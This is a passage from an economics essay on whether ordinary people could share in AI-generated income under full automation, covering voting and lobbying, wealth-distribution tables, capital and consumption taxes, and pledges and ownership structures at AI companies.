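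Most of this dispute concerns people who are not especially rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which Enns notes two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn between them. Under full automation, those teachers would lose their wages like everyone else and would probably want the same taxes on machines. Their opponents would be the very rich, and Gilens's data provide no reliable evidence about them. Enns thinks the very rich probably do have undue influence.

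Real lobbying is less decisive than in Saint-Paul's model of competing oligarchs, but money does buy attention. In an experiment that the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, an activist group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the request said the attendees were donors, they were at least three times as likely to meet senior staff or the member of Congress.

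### Seven in ten

Americans in 2026 still had their jobs as well as their votes, and on AI they wanted a good deal. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked about a senator's proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund, and 69% supported it. When the question named the senator, Bernie Sanders, support was 64%, including 48% of Republicans in Verasight's report (2026). (Enns works with Verasight as well as teaching at Cornell University.)

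That support may be shallow. Only 21% strongly backed the unnamed senator's plan, and respondents could not answer "unsure". Fortune reported that Sanders introduced the bill on the day the survey began, so many respondents probably reacted to a single sentence. Schena (2026) adds that such a fund would require many hard choices, which the question did not mention. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a separate survey that month, people could choose as many of seven policies as they liked. Only 40% chose the most popular one, taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend, though just 9% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

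Congress has been slow to respond even to milder demands. Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) complained in *Milken-Harris Poll* that Washington had not delivered government programmes to prepare workers for AI, though 80% of Americans wanted them.

Voters had more success locally. In 2026, some American towns voted against data centres in ballot measures. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These towns were not typical, since someone there cared enough to get the question onto the ballot. But companies with enormous budgets lost to people who had little except a vote, because the companies needed local land and permits.

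A town that can refuse a data centre can also ask for something in return for allowing one. But it cannot tax the profits the company makes elsewhere, and the company may find a town that asks for less. Getting a share of the whole economy's income requires a national majority that holds together for years.

AI companies and their investors are spending heavily to influence elections to Congress and the state legislatures. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to oppose what it regards as excessive regulation. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

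Leading the Future follows the example of the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 crypto companies' political groups spent about $40 million in Ohio to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, mostly on advertisements about subjects other than crypto. He lost narrowly in a state that Donald Trump won easily, so the money's effect on the result is uncertain. The spending may have had more effect on politicians elsewhere who feared being targeted next.

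These sums are small beside what owners could lose. Fortune put OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion in June 2026, so half its stock would be worth about $425 billion. The 2024 campaigns for president and Congress cost roughly $15 billion in total. If owners believed voters would take half their shares, they could afford to spend many times what they spend now. That spending might not achieve much, since studies of American general elections usually find that campaign advertising changes few minds, but it may have more effect in primaries and private meetings, which attract less public attention.

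### How to tell if the vote is failing

One defeated bill would prove little, because most proposals fail in the American system. Gilens and Page calculated that even changes with 80% support happened only about 43% of the time. It would be more worrying if candidates who promised a public share of AI income kept winning elections but failing to pass one, particularly if their proposals had lasting majority support and the main opponents were owners. It would be less worrying if voters changed their minds after hearing the costs, since the outcome would then reflect what they wanted.

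The data-centre measures offer an earlier test. State legislatures or Congress could cancel them, and voters could then punish the legislators responsible. If voters tried and nothing changed, their local victories would have achieved little. In countries that tax AI heavily, the test is whether payments to people without work keep pace with the income from machines when different parties govern.

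Changes to who may vote would be the clearest sign. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who supported votes for women, argued that people on poor relief should not vote because they had no right to help themselves to other people's money. Britain barred them from voting until 1918. Under full automation, the same rule would disqualify nearly everyone except the owners.

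## Could ordinary people live from what they own?

Rich countries have far more owners than dr_s's 10,000. ICI's *Ownership of Mutual Funds and Shareholder Sentiment, 2025* (2025), a survey by the American fund industry's trade body, found that 56.4% of American households own mutual funds or similar investments. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) puts the value of American households' shares at $67.8 trillion at the end of 2025, up 18% from a year earlier. Split equally, that would give each American household about $500,000. Australia has spread ownership further by making employers pay the equivalent of 12% of wages into an investment account that belongs to the worker. If machines did all the work, some of their profits would flow into accounts like these.

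Very few people could live from their savings now. In the Federal Reserve's latest survey, the median American family income was $82,200 and the median net worth (what a family owns minus what it owes) was $215,900, according to *The Fed Calls Wealth Inequality "Little Changed." Its Own Tables Disagree* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). At 4% a year, that wealth would bring in about $8,600, roughly a tenth of the income. State pensions don't solve this, because retired people do not own them and taxes on wages largely pay for them. Living from what they own would therefore depend on growth, which could make even a small stake worth a lot.

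### A small stake in a much larger economy

Suppose mean income is 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital. If machines then take over all the work and output rises tenfold, income from capital rises from 40 to 1,000, or 25-fold.

| Income before | Income after | Compared with the new mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60 from wages, 40 from capital | 1,000 | Equal to it |
| 95 from wages, 5 from capital | 125 | An eighth |
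| 100 from wages | 0 | Nothing |

The second person is a quarter richer than before but has fallen from the mean to an eighth of it. This result depends heavily on how much output grows. If output rose only fourfold, this person would have 50, half as much as before. Output would have to rise eightfold for them to break even.

The example also assumes that everyone's capital earns the same return and grows at the same pace. Existing owners might get some of the growth as a windfall, because AI made their companies more profitable. But much of it would come from building more machines, which owners pay for by reinvesting. If capital earned 10% a year, someone who reinvested everything would multiply their income from it 25-fold in 34 years, while the income of someone who spent it all would stay the same. A family that has lost its wages has to buy food with what its capital earns, so it can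 reinvest little or nothing.

### Who owns what

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were invested in the same fund, income would become as unequal as wealth. They put the coefficient for shares in public companies at well over 0.9.

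The table below gives a rough check based on more recent figures, assuming that mean income has risen from 100 to 1,000 and all of it comes from capital. It covers two cases, one where every kind of wealth earns the same rate of return and one where only stocks earn anything.

| American households | Share of wealth | Income if all wealth earns the same | Share of stocks | Income if only stocks earn |
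|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 32.5% | 32,500 | 51% | 51,000 |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 4,000 | 37% | 4,100 |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 720 | 11% | 275 |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 46 | 1% | 22 |

The wealth shares, which are for the second quarter of 2026, and the 51% figure come from *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). The richest tenth hold 88% of stocks outside retirement accounts, according to *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026), and the bottom half hold 1.1%, according to FRED's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The remaining stock shares follow by subtraction.

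Households in the third row would, on average, have incomes well above today's mean of 100 in either case. The bottom half would average 46. The median family's income today is 57 on the same scale, so many in the bottom half would lose income even after a tenfold rise in output. The median family falls on the border between these two groups. In 2022 it owned about 18% of mean wealth, which would bring in 180 if all wealth earned the same return. That is about three times today's median income but less than a fifth of the new mean.

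Trammell calculated the 0.9 for shares by supposing that everyone within each of these four groups owned the same amount. This method gives a minimum, because evening out a group without changing its total moves shares from people with more to people with less, which can only lower the coefficient. Trammell writes that the result is not a minimum, since making each group more equal can sometimes raise the coefficient for the whole population, but that cannot happen when each group is made completely equal and keeps the same total. The 2026 figures give a minimum of 0.87, so the true value may well be above 0.9, as he says. The same method gives at least 0.75 for wealth, so his figure is probably too low. He originally used 0.83, from a report by the bank UBS, and replaced it after UBS took the report offline. His figure for income looks low too, since the Census Bureau's measure of income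 before tax is about 0.49.

The stock data leave out many retirement accounts, where middle-income families keep much of their wealth. They also include privately held corporations, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts*, so they do not measure ownership of public companies alone.

Trammell also reports that 42% of Americans owned no stock in 2022, and that this share had been falling. By 2025 it had risen to 44% of families, even counting stock held through funds and retirement accounts (Beren, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that income inequality fell slightly over the same three years. But Bureaucracy Times points out that the comparison starts from 2021, a record year for capital gains, so top incomes were likely to fall anyway.

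Much of the inequality in wealth is between the old and the young. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) reports that stock gains have put families headed by someone 75 or older ahead of every other age group. Median wealth among families headed by someone under 35 fell by 23% in three years, to $33,000. That hardly makes them poor today, because a newly qualified doctor with large debts can expect forty years of good pay. Full automation would eliminate that pay but not the debts. Wealth figures therefore exaggerate the inequality in people's prospects now, but would measure it accurately once nobody earned wages.

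### A house in Kansas City

The table's first income column probably overstates what ordinary families would receive, because much of their wealth is in their homes. Property makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost the worst asset to own during a leap in automation, because it does not help to make computers, robots or energy, and very rich people will not want it. Land might eventually become valuable as solar panels and robot factories spread, but a typical house comes with very little of it. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of a home's value comes from the building, which wears out, or from being near other people, which may matter less when nobody commutes.

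This argument is convincing about the house as an investment, but its owner also lives in it. American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, and a family that has paid off its mortgage avoids much of that cost whatever happens to the house's price. It would still need money for food, repairs and property tax. A family that rents, or whose mortgage depends on two salaries, would not have this protection.

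Ordinary savers may also be unable to buy the fastest-growing assets. When the essay appeared, an American with an ordinary retirement account could not invest directly in Elon Musk's AI company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could and did. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this partly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can send experts to examine the technology in confidence, but small investors can't, and the company would lose some of its advantage if it told everyone how the technology worked.

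Small savers get some of these gains indirectly, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, and many private companies eventually sell shares to the public, though their fastest growth may be over by then. Companies go public largely to reach more investors, and Trammell and Patel expect fewer to do so if a handful of people hold nearly all the money. AI could instead reverse the trend by making companies easier to value or small savings cheaper to pool. Even then, Trammell and Patel doubt that the poor would earn higher returns than the rich.

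### How the gaps would grow

If everyone saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no sudden losses, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income would settle at perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But the rich have usually saved a larger share of their income. They can also earn higher returns, because good advice and careful research cost about the same for a large investment as for a small one. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

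Small differences in saving and returns add up over time. Suppose capital earns 10% a year. A family that saves half of that income grows its wealth by 5% a year, and one that saves nine-tenths grows it by 9%. After fifty years, the ratio of the second family's wealth to the first's is six and a half times what it was at the start. If the second family also earns 12%, the ratio is nearly fifteen times what it was. The first family still has more than eleven times its original wealth, so the widening gap need not make anybody poor, and the people in danger are those who cannot save at all.

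Starting everyone off equal would not prevent this. In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) model an economy in which people begin adult life with no assets, save as they go, and leave nothing to their children. Automation raises the return on wealth, so those who live longer build up larger fortunes. Among people with the same wage, the spread of incomes depends only on capital's share of income after depreciation (a). Their result implies that the Gini coefficient within such a group is a/(2 − a) and that its richest 1% receive 0.01^(1−a) of the group's income.

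| Capital's share (a) | Gini coefficient | Income of the richest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 79% |

Real economies also have inheritance, luck and unequal wages, which usually make inequality worse. And the model depends on wages to get people started, because a young person with no wages and no inheritance would have nothing to save and would never become an owner.

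### Who pays a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel want a global, progressive tax on capital to stop this process. Albrecht thinks such a tax would mostly hurt workers while people still work for a living. If the tax cuts the return on new machines below what savers require, savers spend their money instead, the machines don't get built, and wages fall. A global tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still choose to spend it rather than save.

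The Cobb–Douglas formula gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Suppose output is 100, with 60 going to workers, and savers require a 4% return after tax. If the state takes half of all returns, capital must earn 8% before tax, so owners let the stock of machines shrink by about two-thirds. Output falls to 63 and wages to 38. The tax raises about 13, so workers end up worse off even if the state gives them all of it. If machines lose a tenth of their value each year and owners can deduct the loss, wages fall by only 15%, and the tax revenue almost makes up for it.

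These results depend on savers refusing any return below 4%, an assumption Moll and colleagues consider extreme. In their model, the supply of capital responds only partly to the return, so owners would bear some of the tax. The objection also would not apply under full automation, because there would be no wages left to cut. A capital tax would then still slow growth, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge, and probably by more than it does today. Albrecht has shown that the timing of a tax matters, not that a tax would never work.

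His other objection, that labour's share might fall a long way without reaching zero, is more hopeful for ordinary people. Suppose workers still receive a tenth of income after the tenfold rise in output. Total wages would rise from 60 to 100, and capital income from 40 to 900. The person who had 95 from wages and 5 from capital might then receive about 158 from wages and 113 from capital. The total, 271, is more than twice what they would have if labour's share were zero. Hourly wages could still collapse under full automation, even for people who kept a job.

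### Would the deeds still count?

Shares and houses are worth something only while other people respect the owner's claim. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that inequality would grow without limit on Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he thinks they left several of those assumptions unstated. One is that governments would keep respecting private property for ever and on any scale, even when people own whole galaxies. He finds this especially odd in an essay that calls for heavy taxes on wealth, because he sees such taxes as a mild way of not respecting private property. He also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who expects ideas about property to change considerably if AI brings abundance.

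History supports the doubt. In 1918 the new Soviet government refused to honour the tsar's debts, and more than a million French savers, many of them far from rich, lost what they had lent to Russia. Five years later, inflation destroyed the savings of much of the German middle class. Mowshowitz's point weakens the prediction that a few families will own everything for ever, but it is no comfort to someone living on 125 from a pension fund. A government that stopped honouring claims might not start with the largest ones, whose owners can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

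Mowshowitz also doubts that extreme inequality would matter much in itself. He would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He argues that a very small tax would let everyone live in comfort in such a rich world. In the tenfold example above, a tenth of all income could pay every person 100, which is today's mean. He worries about inequality because money buys power, and he doubts that voters could still impose the tax once they had no economic or military importance. Small shareholders would have the same difficulty defending their property.

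### New fortunes for old

Great changes in technology have often displaced the people who were rich before them, as when British landlords lost ground to mill owners during the industrial revolution. Some critics expect AI to do the same to today's rich. They argue that once intelligence is cheap, the profits will go to whoever owns the next bottleneck, which might be energy, minerals or something nobody has thought of yet. In a comment on Trammell's essay, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author adds that new kinds of capital would appear faster than investors could include them in a broad fund, so people who simply held on to their shares would own less and less of the economy.

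Trammell and Patel partly agree. Most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who bought and sold goods, rather than to railway engineers or owners. So nobody can be sure that today's AI shares will be the ones that pay. That is a serious risk for a family with one house and one pension account, because it could not earn back its losses.

But new bottlenecks would help people who own nothing only if they came to own a share of them. In the past, people could often do this by working. A founder with an idea could persuade investors to fund it and still keep a large part of the company. Forbes counts about two-thirds of the 400 richest Americans as self-made. Trammell and Patel think people could no longer gain wealth this way under full automation, because the entrepreneurs would be machines that somebody already owned. Old fortunes might still collapse, but most of the gains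 would then go to other investors.

Rudolf Laine extends this argument to social position. Money is surprisingly bad at buying talent today, he argues, because investors struggle to recognise it and the best people often care about something other than pay. His example is Jeff Bezos, who had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. Elon Musk founded SpaceX two years later, and it overtook Blue Origin. Once the best scientist or manager is a program that anyone can copy, whoever has the most money can hire the most talent. A venture capital fund could start hundreds of companies without a single human founder. People without money would lose their chance to overtake people who have it, and a person's place in society would depend on what their family owned when machines replaced human labour.

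The rocket example is weaker than it looks, because SpaceX also raised a great deal of money. Laine's broader point holds better for starting companies than for politics, where voters may continue to want human candidates. Some positions would also change, as patient families overtook impatient ones of similar wealth and some heirs gambled their money away. Trammell and Patel advise people who want a meaningful share of the future to invest unusually boldly, but warn that most who do will go bust.

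Families could still easily become poorer, though. A family that sold its shares to pay for an operation would have no wages to buy them back with, and neither would its children. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that, without other redistribution, the state might have to limit how fast people can spend what they own.

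## If sharing became cheap, would those in control do it unasked?

A family without wages or shares would have to live on what others gave it. Optimists think this could work because giving would cost the owners of the machines little. If output grows m-fold and the population stays the same, paying everyone today's mean income would take 1/m of all income.

| Growth in output | Share of income needed | Years at 2% growth | Years at 18% growth |
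|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 50% | 35 | 4 |
| Tenfold | 10% | 116 | 14 |
| Hundredfold | 1% | 233 | 28 |

The last column uses the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's automated economy. After hundredfold growth, owners could pay everybody today's mean income and keep 99% of the income from the machines. The median American family, whose income is now 57% of the mean, would have about 75% more income than today, though still far less than the owners.

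### Everyone a Qatari

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, because other income would more than replace them. They compare the future to Qatar, whose citizens can retire at 50 on pensions of at least $5,700 a month while migrants do most of the work. Robots would take the migrants' place, and all of humanity would live like the citizens. They consider a tenfold rise in output very conservative, and calculate that if American tax revenue rose in proportion, the country could lower its retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

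The United States could afford the payments, which would total about $40 trillion for some 270 million adults, or roughly an eighth of an economy ten times its present size. But that assumes tax revenue would grow along with output, which is in doubt. Most federal revenue now comes from taxes on pay and would disappear along with wages. To collect ten times as much, Congress would have to tax the machines' owners far more heavily than it does today.

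Barnett and his colleagues expect governments to share the wealth because social spending in rich countries has risen for a century, from under 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%. They add that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they could. Both points are fair, but they are drawn from countries where poor people could vote and employers needed workers, so they are weak evidence of what owners would do unasked.

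The essay's other precedent is the decline of child labour. As machines made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work and supported them instead. But parents love their children, and owners of robots have no such tie to billions of strangers. Barnett and his colleagues also founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the optimistic answer. They concede that people who own almost nothing might starve, though they consider the risk small for citizens of rich democracies.

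### An eighth of the drinks bill

Rich countries could already help the world's poorest people for very little. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses household surveys from 34 countries, home to 76% of the people who live on less than $2.15 a day (at 2017 prices). If governments knew exactly how poor each household was, they could bring everyone up to that line for 0.08% of world output. They don't, so the study bases payments on things officials can check, such as what a house is made of. Some of the money then goes to people who need less of it, which raises the cost. Cutting the worldwide rate of extreme poverty to 1% would take $304 billion a year, which is 0.28% of world output and an eighth of what the world spends on alcohol.

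The payments would cost the rich OECD countries 0.47% of their output. Giving everyone today's mean income would take that small a share of output only after output had grown more than 200-fold. So rich countries already have the kind of choice that optimists expect the owners of AI to have, and they have not paid. Most of the poor countries can't afford the payments themselves, which would take 16% of national output in the average country studied.

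OECD donors gave 0.21% of world output in aid in 2023, and about a seventh of that paid for refugees inside the donor countries. Aid has fallen sharply since then, especially from the United States, which closed its main aid agency in July 2025. Britain announced that year that it would cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 and spend the money on defence. Both economies were growing, so neither country cut aid because it had become poorer.

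In an early 2026 survey of nine rich countries, reported in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, 73.5% supported giving 0.5% of national output to poor countries. Almost 60% said they would personally donate 0.5% of their income if everyone else doing the same would end extreme poverty. But saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to give. The second question also assumed that others would donate, which donors normally can't count on, and one person's donation will not end poverty. The people who would benefit can't vote in the donor countries, so a minister who needs money for something else can cut aid at little political risk.

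The gap exists despite widespread generosity. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, according to a TechCrunch count cited in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). That is twice the yearly cost of ending extreme poverty. Usually only about 6% of American donations go to international causes, while far more goes to churches, schools and hospitals nearer home. People without work in a rich country might therefore do better than the world's poorest have, if the owners still thought of them as neighbours.

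### What billionaires give

The very rich give away large sums, but these are a small share of their wealth. Fortune put America's "megagifts" in 2025 at $19.2 billion, a third of it from MacKenzie Scott. Even if all of that had come from the 400 richest Americans, it would have been about 0.3% of their wealth, which Forbes estimated at $6.6 trillion. Forbes has found in recent years that most of the 400 have given away less than 5% of their fortunes over their lifetimes, and that only about ten have given away 20% or more.

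Some intend to give later. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, reported in 2025 that among the original signers still living, only one couple had given away that much. Many of the others had given billions, but their investments had grown faster than they gave. If AI raised the return on capital, people who put off giving would fall behind on their pledge even faster.

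### Shares for the public

AI companies and their founders have made larger promises. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. In January 2026 Dario Amodei argued that the rich should give, warning of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). The pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the price when Anthropic went public in November. But in its own filing, as Canelakes reports, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so nobody could sue a founder who changed their mind.

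The founders could also keep the promise without losing control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no claim on profits, so they would keep those votes even if they donated all their other shares. A separate trust, however, elects most of the board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects alongside those of shareholders, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

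Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the company would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which might make "direct distributions to specific populations" as well as donations to charities. By the end of that month the company had transferred the shares, which were worth about $74 billion in late November. But Anthropic owns the fund, and nobody outside the company has a legal claim to the money. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the filing to show that the board decides who receives anything until it approves another arrangement.

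The board may also add up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises by half and stays there for most of a period of about six months. A hundredfold rise would include eleven such steps, and the fund could end up with nearly a quarter of the company.

Shares suit this purpose better than cash because their value grows with the machines' income. Anthropic expects the fund, the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations to cover roughly 20% of its shares. If AI companies came to earn half of all income in an economy ten times as large as today's, a fifth of their shares would bring in a tenth of all income, enough to pay everyone today's mean income. That would require every such company to make a similar promise, keep it and spend the money on everyone. Anthropic's share commitments are now worth about $260 billion, which is less than the cost of ending extreme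 poverty for one year.

Elon Musk has promised to give shares directly to children. SpaceX, which now also owns his AI business, will put one share into each active Trump Account, and Musk will add another. Congress created these investment accounts for American children in 2025. Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*, puts the gift at nearly $18 billion if all of the roughly 70 million accounts qualify, or $255 a child. At a 4% annual return, each child would earn about $10 a year.

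SpaceX will issue new shares for its half of the gift, which reduces every existing owner's stake by about 0.5%. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) estimates that Musk's first pledge, of one share per child, came to about 1% of his SpaceX holdings. He will still control about 82% of the votes. The shares belong to the child once they reach an account, which makes this gift harder to take back than Anthropic's. But SpaceX plans to deliver its half in December 2026 and Musk his in June 2027. Musk has also not explained how he would keep his promise to give another share every year.

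These gifts are also not entirely unasked, because the companies still face voters, regulators and lawsuits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies are interested in sharing with the public partly to protect themselves against regulation. The founders may be sincere, but that doesn't solve the commitment problem.

### The profit cap

*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an arrangement OpenAI once had that was designed for abundance. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything beyond that went to a nonprofit. Nobody specified what the nonprofit would do with the money, but the essay's guess is that it would have paid for a basic income.

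In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this with an ordinary shareholding. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the company and own roughly 26% of it, a stake worth about $130 billion. eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that the change removed the cap.

To see what the nonprofit gave up, suppose investors had put in $10 billion under the old rule. They could have received at most $1 trillion.

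| What the company turns out to be worth | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

In this example, the new arrangement is better for the nonprofit if the company does only fairly well, and far worse if AI transforms the economy. The table leaves out some extra shares the Foundation will receive if the company's value rises far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, doubts that the company would honour its promise of these shares. He points out that OpenAI's president had defended the cap by saying success would create orders of magnitude more value than any existing company had.

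The cap was more binding than the Anthropic founders' pledge because it was part of OpenAI's legal structure, but it lasted only about six years. OpenAI needed money, and eWeek reports that the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if the company had not restructured. The public had no direct say, but the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, won concessions. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, these include a veto for the nonprofit over new model releases. The nonprofit now owns its shares outright, so the company can't simply cancel them. Still, the case is a bad sign for voluntary caps, because the investors and the company gave this one up just as it began to look valuable.

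### What would not get cheaper

Machines can make more of most things, but not land. Suppose land and energy always earn a fifth of all income, and people need half of both to live as they do now. That half costs a tenth of all income today and would still cost a tenth after output had grown a hundredfold, because rents and energy prices would have risen with total income. Everything else people buy now would cost only about 1% of income, so living as they do today would take around 11% of all income instead of 1%. If demand from machines raised the share going to land and energy to two-fifths, it would take more than 20%.

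Machines may not compete much with people for land or energy, since they can work in deserts and at sea, where few people live or farm, and better technology could make energy plentiful. But if an owner gave everyone a fixed sum of money, it might buy less food each year, even while robots and films became nearly free.

People also care how they compare with others. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked students and staff at Harvard to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with the same prices in both cases. About half chose the smaller income. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that a comfortable payment would not satisfy everybody who fell behind. But people mostly compare themselves with those they see around them. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a possible far future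 in which the very rich live on worlds of their own and the average person never meets anyone with a different amount of wealth.

Owners' decisions would depend more on their rank among rivals than on how much they would miss the money. If two rivals have 1,000 each and one gives away 10, the giver falls behind. A tax of 10 on both would keep them level, so an owner might accept the tax but refuse to give the same amount alone. Rivalry could also encourage giving, since rich people have long competed to put their names on libraries and hospitals, though monthly payments to strangers offer less public recognition.

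Cheap gifts are also easy to stop. In January 2025 the United States froze nearly all its foreign aid within days of President Trump's inauguration, and some African clinics that supplied HIV drugs closed before anyone could replace the money. The aid was frozen even though it was a tiny part of the American budget, and the patients could not make the donor reconsider.

### If only a few owners cared

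Preventing destitution would require much less generosity than sharing the wealth, and most owners would not have to take part. Supporting every person alive at $2.15 a day would take roughly 4.5% of today's world income, or 0.045% of world income after hundredfold growth. If dr_s's 10,000 owners had equal fortunes, five of them could then pay for everyone by giving all their income, or about 45 could by giving a tenth of it. Only about one owner in 200 would need to be fairly kind, whereas democracy needs millions of voters to agree.

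Today's billionaires haven't ended extreme poverty, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that those in control wouldn't share unasked. Ending it would cost $304 billion a year. At a 4% return, paying that indefinitely would take a fortune of $7.6 trillion, more than the 400 richest Americans own between them. No small group of private people has yet been able to end extreme poverty permanently, so we don't know whether one would. Rich governments have had the money to do it and have chosen not to.

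Generous owners would slowly become less wealthy relative to selfish ones. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, most owners reinvest 90% of their income, and the generous ones reinvest 80% and give 10% away. After fifty years, the generous owners' wealth relative to the others' would have fallen by about 37%. But their own wealth would have grown 47-fold, so keeping the same number of people alive would cost them a much smaller share of their income, unless land had become far more expensive.

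So a few kind owners could probably afford to keep everyone from starving, though $2.15 a day is far below what the average person has now. They would also need access to the people in need. During a famine in 1921, Lenin's government let an American relief organisation into Russia, and the organisation fed about ten million people a day at the peak of its work. In 1932 and 1933 Stalin's government denied there was a famine and turned away offers of foreign help, and millions died.

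## Which taxes and funds could secure a share in advance?

A tax or a public fund can give people a claim on the income from machines without relying on the owners' generosity. To work under full automation, it would have to draw on income from capital. It would also have to last after people had lost the bargaining power that won it. Economists have worked out how to design the taxes in some detail but have written much less about how to make a scheme last.

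### From wages to spending

Rich countries raise about half their tax revenue from personal income tax and social security contributions, which fall mostly on pay. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), show that as labour's share of income falls towards zero, so does the maximum revenue from taxing labour. They propose that governments then rely on taxes on consumption, such as value added tax. Taxes on capital would become the main source only once people no longer consumed most of what machines produced.

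A tax on spending falls on money from any source when someone spends it. At a rate of 25%, $100 buys $80 worth of goods, whether it came from wages or savings, so the tax works like a 20% tax on wages plus a one-off 20% tax on everything people already own. It also doesn't reduce the return on saving. If capital earns 10%, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, which is still 10% more. A 50% tax on income from capital would cut that return to 5%, and owners might then build fewer machines.

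Taxes on spending often fall hardest on the poor, who spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and Lockwood would offset this by paying the revenue out equally. If one person spends 40 before tax and another spends 1,000, a 25% tax takes 10 from the first and 250 from the second. Each gets back 130, so the poorer person gains 120.

A consumption tax collects little from an owner who spends only a small share of their income. Under a 25% tax, someone with an income of $1 billion who spends 1% of it would pay $2.5 million, or 0.25% of their income. The state would collect the rest only when the owner spent the money, and some fortunes may never be spent.

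Korinek and Lockwood also favour heavy taxes on rents, because taxing land or a monopoly's excess profit does not discourage production. They expect new rents from radio spectrum, satellite orbits and perhaps unique collections of data. But rents are hard to distinguish from the returns on risky investments. An investor who puts $1 billion into each of ten AI companies may lose everything on nine and own $12 billion of the tenth. A 90% tax on the gain from the tenth would turn a $2 billion overall profit into a $7.9 billion loss and deter future investors.

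### A harvest from the machines

For the later stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI that owns all the capital, spends some of it on its own purposes and reinvests the rest, so consumption taxes would raise nothing. They point out that the same equations can describe a few human owners who already have all they want and reinvest nearly everything, which is closer to dr_s's 10,000 owners.

They compare the capital to a growing tree and ask how much of it the state should cut each year for people to live on. In the simplest version, the answer depends only on how patient people are. If they value satisfaction next year at 96% of the same satisfaction now, the state should take 4% of the capital each year. This is a much heavier tax than 4% of the capital's growth. Suppose capital grows by 20% a year, so that 100 becomes 120 in the first year. The state takes 4.8, about a quarter of the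 growth, and leaves 115.2 to grow again. People's income from the tax would then rise by about 15% a year.

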